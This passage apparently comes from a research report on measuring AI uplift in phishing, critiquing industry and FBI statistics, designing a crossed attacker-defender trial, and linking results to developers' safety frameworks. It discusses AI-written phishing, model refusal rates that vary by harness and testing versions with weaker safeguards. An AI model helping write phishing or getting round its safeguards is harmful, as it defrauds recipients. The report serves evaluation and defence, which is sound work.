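But a provider sees only its own users. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, as the researchers in Braunschweig did, leaves no record with any provider. Attackers can also buy AI tools on a criminal market, where KnowBe4 found products priced from $4.73 to $3,000.

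Providers can also report only the misuse they recognise. Requests for phishing text can look harmless, so published cases probably overrepresent attackers who were careless or openly asked for help with a crime. This makes trends hard to interpret. If a provider bans 40 phishing accounts one year and 80 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the provider may have become better at finding it.

Even when a model provider catches an attacker, the attacker's conversation with the model rarely shows whether anyone clicked or paid. It can establish that the attacker used a model to write phishing messages, but showing that the model improved the results would require data from the recipients and a comparison with similar attacks that didn't use a model.

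Microsoft is unusually well placed to make that comparison, because it offers AI models, screens five billion emails a day and investigates break-ins. Its *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025) lists phishing campaigns and convincing fraudulent messages among attackers' uses of AI, and concludes that AI has made social engineering significantly more persuasive and easier to scale. But the report's figures from Microsoft's own systems don't establish that conclusion.

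Microsoft reports that attacks on user accounts rose by 32% in the first half of 2025 and suggests that convincing AI-written lures may be one reason. The report also says that more than 97% of these attacks were attempts to guess passwords, which don't involve a lure. If attacks rose from 100 to 132, fewer than four of the 132 were something other than password guessing. Even if all of those were new and used AI-written messages, they would explain less than an eighth of the increase.

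Microsoft's investigations of break-ins don't show a clear change either. Between its 2024 and 2025 financial years, the share that began with phishing fell from 8% to 6%, while the share that began with other social engineering rose from 8% to 10%, so the total stayed at 16%. These are shares of the cases Microsoft investigated, so the number of phishing break-ins could have risen even as their share fell. Elsewhere in the same report, Microsoft attributes 28% of breaches to phishing and social engineering, which suggests that these shares depend heavily on how it classifies a case.

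Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* describes an August 2025 case in which attackers tried to steal logins from US organisations. Microsoft's Security Copilot analysed the code in a malicious file, and Microsoft concluded that a language model had written it, partly because the code had unusually descriptive names and an overcomplicated structure. This is reasonable evidence that the attackers used a model, but it doesn't show that the model made the attack more successful.

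### The FBI's first AI figures

The FBI's IC3, which gets its information from victims, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up 17% from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Phishing and spoofing again drew the most complaints, but the number fell about 1% from the year before, to 191,561, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

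That slight fall doesn't show that phishing stopped growing. Few people report a phishing email that they recognise and delete, and the costly cases may be recorded as another type of crime. If models make phishing harder to recognise, complaints could fall while the number of victims rises.

In 2025, IC3 reported AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the breakdown by type of fraud.

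| Type of crime | Reported losses | Losses recorded as AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | Over $30 million | About 1% |

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't mean that AI doubles what criminals steal, because investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, and its victims lose far more than most whether or not the criminals use AI.

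The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low, since a victim often can't tell whether a model wrote an email. Only $632 million of the $8.6 billion in investment fraud was confirmed as AI-assisted. iTnews suggests that most victims failed to recognise AI's role, but the remaining frauds may not have used AI at all. Some victims may also blame AI for a convincing message that a person wrote.

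AI's apparent share of business email compromise depends on whether one counts attacks or losses. In April 2025, models wrote at least 14% of the attacks that Barracuda caught, but AI-related cases account for only about 1% of the losses reported to IC3 that year. Unrecognised AI use could explain much of this gap. The model-written emails might have been less successful, or a few very large thefts without AI might dominate the losses. The available figures can't separate these explanations.

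### Why rising losses don't measure uplift

Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, but they were already rising quickly long before attackers had language models. According to ASIS International, they grew from $1 billion in 2015 to $16.6 billion in 2024. That is an average increase of more than a third each year, so growth in 2025 was slower than average.

Other changes also affect the total. Losses involving cryptocurrency rose from $9.2 billion to $11.3 billion in 2025, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). That $2.1 billion rise is about half of the overall increase. Some of those frauds probably also used AI, so the increase can't be divided between cryptocurrency and models.

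The new AI category doesn't solve this problem. As PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* points out, IC3 didn't track it in 2024, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. A rise in 2026 could also occur because more victims may have learned to mention AI in their complaints. Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud would include thefts the same criminals would have committed without a model.

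Losses also depend on what defenders do. If a better filter cancels out a doubled click rate, as in the earlier example, losses stay the same even though both sides have improved. Losses can therefore hold steady even when language models help attackers a lot, and can rise even when the models help defenders a lot.

Historical data would be more informative if models had become useful to attackers at different times in different places. For example, researchers could take a language that early models wrote badly and later ones wrote well, and check whether losses among its speakers rose relative to losses among English speakers after the improvement. They would need consistent crime figures for both groups and would have to account for changes in defences. Barracuda's data are poorly suited to this because most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken.

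### How 54% became a fact about real phishing

The most widely repeated figures on AI phishing, click rates of 54% and 12%, come from the experiment by Heiding and colleagues with 101 volunteers. The original preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), gives 12% as the click rate for "arbitrary phishing emails", the recycled spam sent to the control group.

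Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025 changed what the figures meant. In the key sentence, quoted in PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, Microsoft compares the 54% for AI-automated phishing with 12% for "standard attempts". The 12% came from a few recycled spam emails, which Microsoft's comparison treats as a benchmark for ordinary phishing. The quoted sentence also leaves out the volunteers and the human experts, who did just as well as the AI. An endnote in Microsoft's report cites the preprint but mentions only the separate claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

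A shorter summary from Microsoft makes the figures look even more like observations of real attacks. It places the 54% click rate between statistics on 15.9 billion monitored attempts to create accounts and on ransomware incidents. It also lists the click rate under "Speed", although it doesn't measure speed. A reader would have little reason to suspect that the comparison rests on 17 clicks among 52 people.

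Later articles' descriptions strayed further from the experiment. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* described the 12% as the rate for "conventional" phishing. The email security company Paubox wrote that Microsoft's report had "measured" both rates, and that the 12% was for emails "written manually". By April 2026, The Register was citing Microsoft for the claim that campaigns with AI lures are 4.5 times more effective than "human-crafted" ones.

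That last version contradicts the experiment, in which the automated emails and the human experts' emails had the same click rate. The 4.5 comes from the comparison with recycled spam.

Microsoft could help replace these figures with real ones. Mail companies that record clicks could estimate which phishing emails language models wrote, as Barracuda's team did, and compare their click rates with those of human-written phishing sent to similar recipients. This comparison would describe real phishing, but it would not isolate uplift, because attackers who use models may also be better at choosing targets.

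## How to design a trial that measures both sides

To show whether compromises rise or fall when attackers and defenders both use models, a trial has to vary the tools on both sides and measure every combination.

### Nine combinations

The organisers hire security testers to play the attackers and randomly assign each to work with no language model, the best existing model, or the new model. The defence comes in the same three versions, and the one without a model still has the company's ordinary filter. The organisers then test every set of attack messages against every defence.

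| Attackers use | Defence without a model | Defence with the best existing model | Defence with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Starting point | Defenders' uplift from the existing model | Defenders' uplift from the new model |
| Best existing model | Attackers' uplift from the existing model | Present situation | Defenders' marginal uplift |
| New model | Attackers' uplift from the new model | Attackers' marginal uplift | Net change if both sides switch |

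Comparing a cell in the first row or column with the starting point measures uplift over having no model. Comparing the other three outer cells with the centre measures what the new model adds beyond the best existing one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research should focus on marginal uplift, measured against conventional tools. Those tools now include free chatbots, so the centre is the realistic comparison for most attackers.

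The no-model row is also becoming hard to fill. *Cyborg evals* reports that 30% to 50% of the software developers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. That article and *cyborg uplift studies* both propose comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one.

Dropping the no-model group would save money, but it could hide a cumulative increase over several releases. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the difficulties described by 16 people who had run uplift studies, one of whom called this a "boiling frog" problem. A reasonable compromise is to include a no-model group every year or two instead of at every release.

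Separate experiments on each tool can't replace the crossed design, because the combined effect of two tools isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, tested two defences, separately and together, on 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry. Without either defence, 22% of employees gave away their password. An information campaign lowered that by 6 percentage points, and a practice phishing email lowered it by 8. Employees who got both would have shown a drop of 14 points if the effects were additive, but they did hardly better than those who got only the practice email.

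Research on hacking has come closer to testing both sides. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 25 real software systems with 40 known flaws and had them find, exploit or repair the flaws. This puts attack and defence on the same systems, but the researchers tested each repair against an exploit they had written themselves, not against the agents' attacks. In the contests in *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), attacking and defending agents operated at the same time, and the researchers varied which of them received strategic guidance. Guiding only the attacker didn't make up for leaving the defender unguided. But no people had to decide whether to click, so the result may not carry over to phishing.

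### Equal conditions

The groups on each side should differ only in their model. *BountyBench* shows how much other differences can matter. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 87.5% of the flaws and exploited 57.5%. In a simpler agent that the researchers built, it repaired 60% and exploited 67.5%. The same model therefore looked better at defence in one tool and better at attack in the other. (The simpler agent used the model's extended reasoning mode, which may explain part of the difference.)

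Budgets can also affect the results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares attacking and defending agents on cost as well as success, cites evidence that prompts, tools and repeated attempts can substantially change an agent's results. A phishing trial could give every attacker eight hours and $50, whichever model they use, if any. Attackers without a model could spend the money on translation, for example. The defenders would have the same analyst hours and spending limit in all three versions of the trial. Attackers and defenders don't need equal budgets, since they don't have them in real life.

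Fixing the working time lets the trial also measure how much a model increases the number of messages produced.

Real criminals won't enrol, so the testers have to stand in for them. The organisers should measure each tester's phishing skill and experience with AI beforehand, then randomly assign people within each skill level. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected someone who had never used generative AI to gain little from it at first, but possibly much more after six months of learning. A short training course for everyone would make the result less dependent on the testers' prior experience with AI.

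Testers also need a reason to try hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance. Paying testers for each simulated compromise would imitate a criminal's motive, but it would also tempt the no-model group to use a chatbot secretly. The practitioners suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end for anyone who admits to cheating.

Some researchers would exclude participants who were assigned to work without a language model but used one anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in their assigned group. This is safer because the participants who cheat may be those who were struggling, and removing them would make unaided attackers look better than they are.

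The model can change during a trial. One practitioner noticed a model refusing more requests after an update, and no longer had access to the earlier version. The developer should therefore guarantee access to one fixed version until the trial ends.

The organisers also have to decide whether to give attackers the public version of the model or a version with fewer safeguards. Testing the public version shows what a criminal could do on release day, while testing the other shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. Results from one version shouldn't be used to judge the other. In *BountyBench*, OpenAI's o3 refused 14.1% of the time in the company's own coding tool but only 0.37% of the time in the researchers' agent.

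On the defenders' side, all three versions need the same false alarm limit, such as 0.1% of legitimate mail. Otherwise the new model could appear better just by blocking more mail. *BountyBench* similarly counts a repair only if the software still works afterwards. The organisers should set each filter's cut-off on one sample of the company's recent mail and check it on another. With 100,000 legitimate messages in the second sample, a 0.1% rate means about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% of its value.

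### Four cells and three headlines

A hypothetical example shows why researchers must publish the results from every cell. Attackers send 10,000 emails in each of four cells, and 40% of clicks in every cell lead to a compromise. "Old" means the best existing model. The example leaves out containment.

| | Blocked | Delivered | Click rate | Clicks | Compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack, old defence | 90% | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 16 |
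| New attack, old defence | 80% | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 80 |
| Old attack, new defence | 98% | 200 | 4% | 8 | 3.2 |
| New attack, new defence | 95% | 500 | 10% | 50 | 20 |

If only the attackers switch, compromises rise from 16 to 80, and someone who opposes the release could correctly report that attackers gained fivefold. If only the defenders switch, compromises fall from 16 to 3.2, and a company selling the new filter could correctly report that defenders cut them by 80%. If both sides switch, compromises rise by a quarter, from 16 to 20.

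The number of emails can change the answer again. If the new model lets attackers send three times as many, the last cell has 60 compromises, nearly four times the original 16. This assumes that the filter and the recipients respond to 30,000 emails as they did to 10,000. The organisers can test this for the filter by running the larger set through it, without involving any recipients.

Whether the new defence weakens the attackers' advantage depends on whether the advantage is measured as a difference or a ratio. Switching to the new model gives attackers 64 more compromises against the old defence but only 16.8 more against the new one, so the difference shrinks. The ratio grows, because the switch multiplies compromises by 5 against the old defence and by 6.25 against the new one.

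Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a treatment works better in one group of patients than in another. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* warns that different measures of a yes-or-no outcome can lead to very different conclusions, and that researchers should choose one before analysing the data. It recommends the measure most likely to stay the same across groups. For phishing, that may well be the ratio, but the trial should also report the difference because each compromise harms the company.

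### How many recipients?

Suppose the existing model's emails have a click rate of 6% and the new model's have 10%. The number of recipients needed in each group is approximately:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false positive when there is none. The result is about 720 recipients per group, or 1,440 in total.

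Showing that the attackers' gain depends on the defence takes more people. Suppose the new model adds four points to the click rate under the old defence and nothing under the new one, perhaps because the new defence displays better warnings. The trial has to estimate both gains and subtract one from the other. Each of the four cells adds random error, so the variance is twice that of a comparison between two groups of the same size. Each cell therefore needs twice as many people, about 1,440, which brings the total to about 5,760, four times the original.

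*Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain*, an analysis of a medical trial, cites the same fourfold rule. The trial was too small by that rule, so the researchers focused on the size of the estimated effects and treated them as hypotheses for larger trials to test.

The full trial would need about 13,000 recipients, with 1,440 in each of the nine cells. That is feasible, since the hospital training trial by Ho and colleagues included nearly 20,000 employees.

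*Principles and Guidelines* recommends accepting only a 0.5% risk of a false positive for new claims about AI, which raises the required sample size from 720 to about 1,220. The paper allows a looser standard for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, and this trial would qualify.

Compromises are much rarer than clicks, so the net effect is harder to measure precisely. Directly detecting the rise from 16 to 20 compromises per 10,000 emails would take about 176,000 emails in each of those two cells. Filters would stop most of them, but about 17,600 people in one cell and 8,800 in the other would still receive one.

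A trial of realistic size, with 1,440 recipients per cell, could establish that the new model helps attackers against the old defence, but not whether compromises rise or fall once both sides have it. If each filter also checks 10,000 messages from each attack set and recipients respond independently, the 95% interval for the fivefold gain against the old defence would run from about threefold to eightfold. The interval for the net change once both sides have the model would run from about 23% fewer compromises to twice as many. Researchers should publish that interval without claiming a direction.

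A developer may instead want to show that its model adds almost nothing. Showing that the new model raises a 10% click rate by no more than two points takes about 2,800 recipients per group, so a small trial that finds no difference isn't enough.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that there is no objective way to find the optimal size of an uplift study, and that the aim should be to understand how uplift works and how different people interact with AI. A phishing trial should still calculate the sample size it needs to measure clicks, because that calculation is straightforward. It should also record how testers use the model. If most of the gain comes from faster research on targets, for example, a later model with better search could increase the gain even if its writing is no better.

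### Departments and attackers

These calculations treat each recipient as independent, but coworkers warn each other about suspicious emails, and one report can lead the security team to delete every copy. Baillon and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 184 whole organisational units of about 60 employees each. Even that didn't fully separate the groups. After the first test email, someone posted an online notice in one division saying the email was fake, and employees who were not supposed to know about it saw the notice. The division employed 27% of the participants, so the researchers published their results both with and without it. Researchers running a phishing trial should agree beforehand with the IT department on who may post warnings and when.

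People in the same department also tend to behave alike, so 60 colleagues provide less information than 60 unrelated people. The required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Here m is the number of people per department, and ρ is the share of the variation in clicking that comes from differences between departments. With 60 people per department and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 2.18, so the trial would need about 12,600 recipients instead of 5,760, spread over 210 departments. With a ρ of 0.05, it would need about 22,800.

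The organisers can reduce this problem by assigning the defence by department but the type of attack by individual, so that each department receives emails from all three groups of attackers. Differences between departments then largely cancel out when the organisers compare attacks. A clumsy email may alert people to a better one, so only a few people in each department should receive test emails on any one day.

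A security team usually protects the whole company, so this arrangement can't test tools that help analysts. Each team could instead work some weeks with the model and some without it, in random order. That still requires many companies, because teams differ and each contributes only one comparison.

The testers who play the attackers are a sample, just as the recipients are. If three testers use the new model, 10,000 emails are enough to learn a lot about those three but little about other attackers. Suppose the true click rates of testers using the same tool have a standard deviation of four percentage points. Distinguishing an average click rate of 10% from one of 6% would then take about 30 testers per tool with 50 recipients each, or about 20 with 200 recipients each. Fewer than 16 testers per tool wouldn't be enough, however many emails they sent.

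The trial needs about 90 testers, 30 for each of three tools. That is close to the median of 110 participants in the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews.

Recruiting several kinds of organisation matters for similar reasons. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers 95 simulated campaigns at six institutions. The median click rate was 16.7%, but a quarter of the campaigns were below 8.3% and another quarter above 24.2%. A trial at one hospital with a handful of messages could produce a click rate almost anywhere in that range.

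### Several rounds

In the first round, attackers write emails without knowing anything about the defence. Afterwards they learn which ones drew clicks, and defenders examine the messages that employees reported. Both sides then have a fixed time, perhaps two days, to change their methods before the next round.

The feedback should match what each side would learn in real life. Giving defenders a full list of missed attacks, for example, would make them adapt unrealistically well.

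Stopping too early can reverse the result. In the four-cell example, suppose the new filter stops 99% of new-model emails in the first round but only 95% by the third, because attackers have learned from their failures. Compromises in that cell would rise from 4 to 20. Compared with the original 16, that is 75% fewer in a one-round trial but 25% more by the end of a three-round trial. The organisers should fix the number of rounds in advance and publish the results of each.

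Adaptation also complicates the crossed design. All nine cells can share the same three attack sets in the first round. After that, an attacker who keeps facing the new filter will learn to write for it, so each attacker has to stay with one defence, which requires more testers. If money is short, the later rounds could include only the four cells with the existing and new models.

At the end of the trial, the organisers can run the first round's emails through the final filters and the final round's emails through the original filters, without needing any recipients. If the final filters stop many more of the first round's emails than the original filters did, the defence has improved, even if the attackers improved faster.

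Each round needs new recipients, because people may become more careful with practice. In the health care data, the median click rate was 25.1% in an institution's first five campaigns and 13.4% after the tenth. Some of that decline may reflect changes over the years, but if a trial reused its recipients, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the recipients' learning from that of the defenders' progress.

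### Measuring what happens after the click

The main outcome should be the number of simulated compromises each attacker achieves in a fixed amount of working time. Measuring this requires safe substitutes for stolen passwords and payments.

The simplest substitute is a login page that records only whether someone submitted the form. Baillon and colleagues did this at the ministry, where about a third of the employees without training clicked and 22% submitted a password. About two-thirds of clicks led to a compromise, or fewer if some people typed made-up passwords. The page should delete the password in the browser before sending anything to the trial's server.

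A decoy account gives a more reliable count. Each participant receives a login for a system created for the trial, such as a staff discount site with no real data. The phishing page imitates that site, and the organisers can check whether a submitted password matches the one issued without learning anyone's real passwords. People may guard such an account less carefully than their work mailbox, so the measured conversion rate could be too high.

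The organisers can also use decoy accounts to measure containment. When someone gives up a decoy password, the organisers log in to that account from an unfamiliar location, and the security team receives the same alert as it would for a real account. The organisers record how long the team takes to lock the account. If they have decided beforehand that an attacker needs two hours to profit from an account, any account locked sooner counts as contained.

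To test payment fraud, finance staff could receive a request to change the bank details of a fictitious supplier, with the payment system set to reject any transfer to that supplier. To test malicious files, a harmless document could record that someone opened it. Neither test should collect any other data.

The trial should also count employees' reports, false alarms and analyst hours, and convert the results into money where possible. *BountyBench* valued flaws at the rewards companies had paid for them, from $10 to $30,485. By this measure, the best agent at finding new flaws earned $3,720, and the best at repairing flaws earned $14,422. But a reward doesn't equal the damage prevented, and Zhang and colleagues didn't estimate the harm from exploiting the flaws in dollars because it is harder to quantify.

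Nobody loses money in a phishing trial, so it can't measure financial losses directly. The organisers should first publish the number of compromises, broken down by the access each would have given. They can then show total losses under several assumptions about the cost of each type of compromise.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Nine cells allow 36 comparisons between pairs, and multiple rounds and outcomes add more. With a 5% risk of a false positive in each, some would probably look significant even if the tools made no difference. The organisers should therefore register their plan publicly before sending any emails.

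The plan should name one main comparison, such as "new against new" versus the present situation. It should also fix the false alarm limit, the number of rounds, whether to use ratios or differences, and the rules for excluding data. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that researchers should decide beforehand how large an effect has to be to matter in practice. Otherwise, after seeing a four-point rise, a developer could call it small and a critic could call it alarming.

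Attackers will know whether they have a model, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. But recipients, analysts, and the people who judge whether a compromise took place don't need to know who wrote an email. A statistician could write the analysis using data with the group names removed.

If the developer of the new model pays for the trial, an independent team should hold the data and have a contractual right to publish. Paskov and colleagues found that such agreements are possible but depend on the researchers' bargaining power.

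### Consent and limits on harm

Asking people for consent warns them to expect deception. Baillon and colleagues told the ministry's employees about the experiment only after it had ended. They had approval from senior officials and had informed the employees' council. In Braunschweig, the phishing exercise was mandatory and staff couldn't withdraw. Czybik and colleagues justified this partly by pointing out that the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway. That is a good argument for the generic emails, but not for searching the web for facts about each employee, which the university would not otherwise have done.

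Francia and colleagues used a survey because sending messages about real coworkers and projects could put those coworkers and their employers at risk.

One compromise that still uses real inboxes is to ask employees to consent to simulated phishing at some point in the next six months, without telling them the dates. They would also agree that some of the messages would use public information about them, and they could leave the trial at any time. Employees who consent may be more or less cautious than their colleagues, so their click rates wouldn't describe the whole company. Randomly assigning them to groups after they consent would still keep comparisons between the groups fair.

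Some messages should be off limits even with consent, including threats of dismissal and anything about a person's health or family. Messages shouldn't use a real coworker's name unless that coworker has also agreed. Someone has to read every personalised email before it goes out. The researchers in Braunschweig did this and removed four. At 30 seconds each, checking 5,760 emails would take 48 hours.

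This review could distort the results if it removes more emails from one group than from another. For example, a model that writes cruel but effective emails would look weaker than it is if reviewers removed those emails. The reviewers should therefore not know which tool produced an email, and the researchers should publish how many emails were removed from each group.

Employers should receive only combined results, so they can't punish anyone for clicking. An ethics board should approve the deception, and the organisers should explain it to participants soon after their last test email. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends recording harms in every group and setting rules for stopping early. For example, the organisers could pause the trial after a set number of complaints, or as soon as someone acts on a test email in a way that affects a real customer.

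The organisers should also restrict the attackers' tools so that testers can send messages only through the trial's own server and only to enrolled recipients, and should delete all personal profiles afterwards. Publishing the most successful emails and instructions would help criminals. Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, which would let the public see the design and results while approved reviewers examine the sensitive material.

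## Using the results in release decisions and capability thresholds

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they add safeguards or hold a model back. Under most of these frameworks, a new model could triple successful phishing in a trial without crossing any threshold.

### Where phishing fits in the current rules

Capability thresholds are most likely to count phishing as part of a broader hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Phishing can be one step of such an operation, but the framework mentions social engineering only under long-range autonomy, a research category without a threshold.

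Whether automated spear phishing alone would reach High is debatable. In Braunschweig, small models needed about 50 hours of computing to write to more than 3,000 people, a job that would have taken the expert 370 hours. That removes a bottleneck, but the framework's examples are end-to-end attacks and the exploitation of software flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High threshold vague and points out that models could greatly strengthen human attackers before automating anything. An example would be a phishing crew that uses a model to write its emails and does the rest by hand.

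The higher level, Critical, depends even less on phishing. OpenAI first gave a model this rating in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), because Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The rating does not indicate how many people Astra's emails would deceive. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published.

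Some frameworks also cover persuasion or manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025 because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires signatories to assess "harmful manipulation", along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but lets them set the thresholds. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the code and with Californian law. In it, manipulation mainly means influence operations and election interference. OpenAI has set no risk tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory.

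Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation. Meta's February 2025 framework came closest to a phishing threshold, because the outcomes it was meant to prevent included widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Both companies revise these documents, so the wording may have changed.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking or fraud. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current in December. The company assesses cyber offence in a separate framework for Californian law. It deals with scams mainly by finding and stopping the people responsible, as its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes.

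### Is phishing harm too spread out?

These frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, while phishing causes many separate losses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $20.9 billion. Even if a new model doubled those losses, which is far more than anyone has measured, the increase would be well below the framework's damage threshold.

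The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. At Heiding's payoff of $136 per successful attack, one incident would need about 7.4 million victims to reach $1 billion, or 100,000 victims at $10,000 each. Thousands of unrelated criminals could together steal far more than $1 billion without any single incident reaching the threshold.

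Phishing alone therefore doesn't belong under these current catastrophe thresholds. But it can be the first step of a much worse attack, such as one that shuts down a hospital's computers, so evaluators should use the measured chance of a compromise when they assess a model's wider cyber risk. Developers could also set a separate, lower threshold for fraud with milder consequences. If a model crossed it, the developer might give mail providers access a few months before everyone else, or limit automated sending, while continuing development as normal.

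### What attackers already have

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the risk that matters for policy is marginal risk, the amount a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. They were writing about open-weight models, and found that most research on misuse had not measured this. Their method has six steps:

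1. Specify the threat, including who the attacker is.
2. Establish how large the risk is without the model.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Assess how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A trial that tests every combination of attackers' and defenders' tools provides most of what steps 2 to 5 require. Studies showing only that a model can write a convincing email cover just step 1.

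The same argument applies to closed models, because attackers can keep using any open-weight model they have downloaded. Suppose a new closed model wrote as well as the expert in Braunschweig. It would multiply clicks by 4.9 compared with the human-written generic email but only by 2.3 compared with the small open-weight models. The developer should use the second figure when deciding whether to withhold the new model, because attackers would have the small models either way. The figure would be lower still compared with a stronger open-weight model.

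A new model has even less room to reduce writing costs, since the small models' emails cost three cents each. But it could still help attackers a lot at later steps, such as answering suspicious replies or finding something valuable in a stolen mailbox, which an evaluator would miss by comparing only the emails.

Whether a risk counts as new can also depend on the baseline year. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that attackers could not cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. Spear phishing thousands of people for three cents each is net new compared with the tools of 2021, but not compared with a baseline that includes the small models from Braunschweig. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

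Comparing models against a baseline from a fixed year reveals gradual increases, but it also attributes several years of progress to the next model, including progress that nobody can reverse. Evaluators should therefore use the fixed baseline to judge whether companies need better defences, and a current one to judge whether withholding that model would help.

Developers can also use marginal risk as an excuse to release a model, because some other model can nearly always write a good phishing email. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily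 on marginal risk. Anthropic must also acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

### What old experiments are still good for

The main click experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and small open-weight models, all far behind the best models of late 2026, so they can't show how much a model like Astra improves an attacker's results.

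Results from the Braunschweig models are still useful as baselines because anyone can run those models. A new model makes spear phishing more effective only if it outperforms them. Results from closed models are less reliable baselines, because attackers lose access to a closed model if its developer retires it.

Newer models may improve some factors much more than others. A click rate of 54% can't double, but a model that can work unsupervised for many hours might carry out the rest of the attack after the click. These experiments didn't test that stage. The detection tests used older models too, so defenders may also have gained more than the published figures show.

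Reports of misuse don't yet show whether the newest models help attackers more than older ones do. Anthropic describes scams and other abuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its answers), none involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable model classes. This may be because scammers find the older models good enough, or because the newer ones have better safeguards or have been available for less time. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable rather than typical.

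### Three rules that disagree

A developer with results from a crossed trial still needs a rule for turning them into a decision. Three possible rules are:

- **Attacker uplift:** restrict the model if it at least doubles compromises against existing defences.
- **Attacker-defender ratio:** restrict it if the factor by which attackers gain is larger than the factor by which defenders cut compromises.
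- **Expected compromises:** restrict it if compromises would rise by more than 20% with the defences that companies will actually have.

Suppose attackers currently achieve 100 compromises a month in some industry. When a new model comes out, they all switch to it, but the new defence covers only 30% of the companies they target. The table shows three hypothetical models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
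|---|---|---|---|
| **Compromises per month in the trial** | | | |
| Old attack, old defence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New attack, old defence | 300 | 110 | 180 |
| Old attack, new defence | 25 | 98 | 50 |
| New attack, new defence | 75 | 108 | 170 |
| **Calculated from these** | | | |
| Attacker uplift | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Attacker-defender ratio | 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| Expected compromises at 30% coverage | 233 | 109 | 177 |
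| **Decision** | | | |
| Attacker uplift | Restrict | Release | Release |
| Attacker-defender ratio | Release | Restrict | Release |
| Expected compromises | Restrict | Release | Restrict |

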